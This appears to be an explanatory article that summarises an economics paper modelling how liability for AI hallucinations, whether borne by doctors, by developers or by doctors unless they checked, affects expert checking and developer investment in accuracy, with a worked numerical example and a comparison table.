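Liability changes how much care people take, even if nobody tells them to check. But an AI's users can only check its output, while its developer can make it more accurate. This is a drawback of making users liable, even though it may seem cheaper than paying them bonuses to stay vigilant, which get more expensive as AI improves.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models this choice. An expert, such as a doctor, chooses between a safe option and a risky one that may harm a client. The expert can buy advice from an AI, which either is reliable and gives correct advice or hallucinates and gives advice no better than a coin toss. Checking the advice takes effort and exposes only some hallucinations. The developer can spend money to make the AI more reliable, but customers can't see whether it has done so.

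In the paper's numerical example, the risky option is worth 4 points to the doctor and would harm 30% of patients. A harmed patient loses 20 points, and the doctor loses 4 in reputation. A check subtracts 0.2 points and exposes 80% of hallucinations. If the AI is reliable 60% of the time, it recommends the risky option for 62 patients in 100, and six of them would come to harm.

Checking all 62 recommendations takes 12 points of effort. It also leads the doctor to cancel 16 treatments worth 64 points, because most of the hallucinations happen to be right. But it prevents about five of the six harms. A doctor who has to compensate patients saves 115 points this way, so checking is worthwhile. If the developer has to pay instead, the doctor saves only 19 points of reputation and doesn't check.

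The table applies the model to three liability rules. The net benefit is the value of the treatments minus harm, lost reputation, checking and the developer's spending on accuracy.

| Who pays for harm | AI's reliability | Does the doctor check? | Patients harmed per 100 | Net benefit per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI starts at 60% reliability** | | | | |
| Doctor | 60% | Yes | 1.2 | 143 |
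| Developer | 72% | No | 4.2 | 138 |
| Doctor, unless they checked | 62% | Yes | 1.1 | 149 |
| **AI starts at 80% reliability** | | | | |
| Doctor | 80% | Yes | 0.6 | 204 |
| Developer | 89% | No | 1.6 | 219 |
| Doctor, unless they checked | 82% | Yes | 0.5 | 210 |

If the doctor is liable, the developer has no reason to improve the AI, because customers wouldn't see the improvement and wouldn't pay more for it. Making the developer liable leads it to improve the AI, but the doctor then stops checking. In this example, developer liability gives the higher net benefit when the AI's initial reliability is at least about 65%. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may change over time, from one that encourages checking to one that encourages developers to improve accuracy.

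With the better AI, making the developer liable gives a higher net benefit than making the doctor liable, but harms almost three times as many patients. The net benefit is higher because more patients get a treatment that works and nobody spends time checking. A regulator who gives extra weight to preventing harm could reasonably keep the doctor liable for longer.

The third rule, under which doctors escape liability by checking, harms the fewest patients in both cases. But a court would have to establish both whether the doctor checked and what the check found. Otherwise, a doctor with little reputation at stake could check, discover a hallucination, go ahead anyway and leave the developer to pay. Green raises a similar worry about oversight that exists mainly on paper. The rule can also lead doctors to check just to avoid liability, even when checking isn't worth the effort.

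If the developer is liable, an expert who cares a lot about their reputation may stop using an AI altogether, because they know they won't bother to check it and fear the embarrassment of a mistake. Better checking can also make the AI worse, because a liable developer pays only for the errors that checking misses and so has less reason to prevent errors.

The conflict between the rules arises because customers can't observe how accurate the AI is. If they could, the developer could charge more for a better product, and making the expert liable would lead to the right amount of both checking and investment. Independent tests of accuracy might therefore give developers some of the incentive to invest that liability law would otherwise have to provide. The model also assumes that experts and developers can pay for the harm they cause, which a small clinic or a start-up might not be able to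 do.

Liability can't make up for weak verification either. In the example, doctors whose checks would expose fewer than about 11% of hallucinations never check, even if they have to pay for all the harm. They either follow the AI and pay for its mistakes or stop using it. Liability would still compensate patients, but the doctors would be like Elish's operators, who take the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing.
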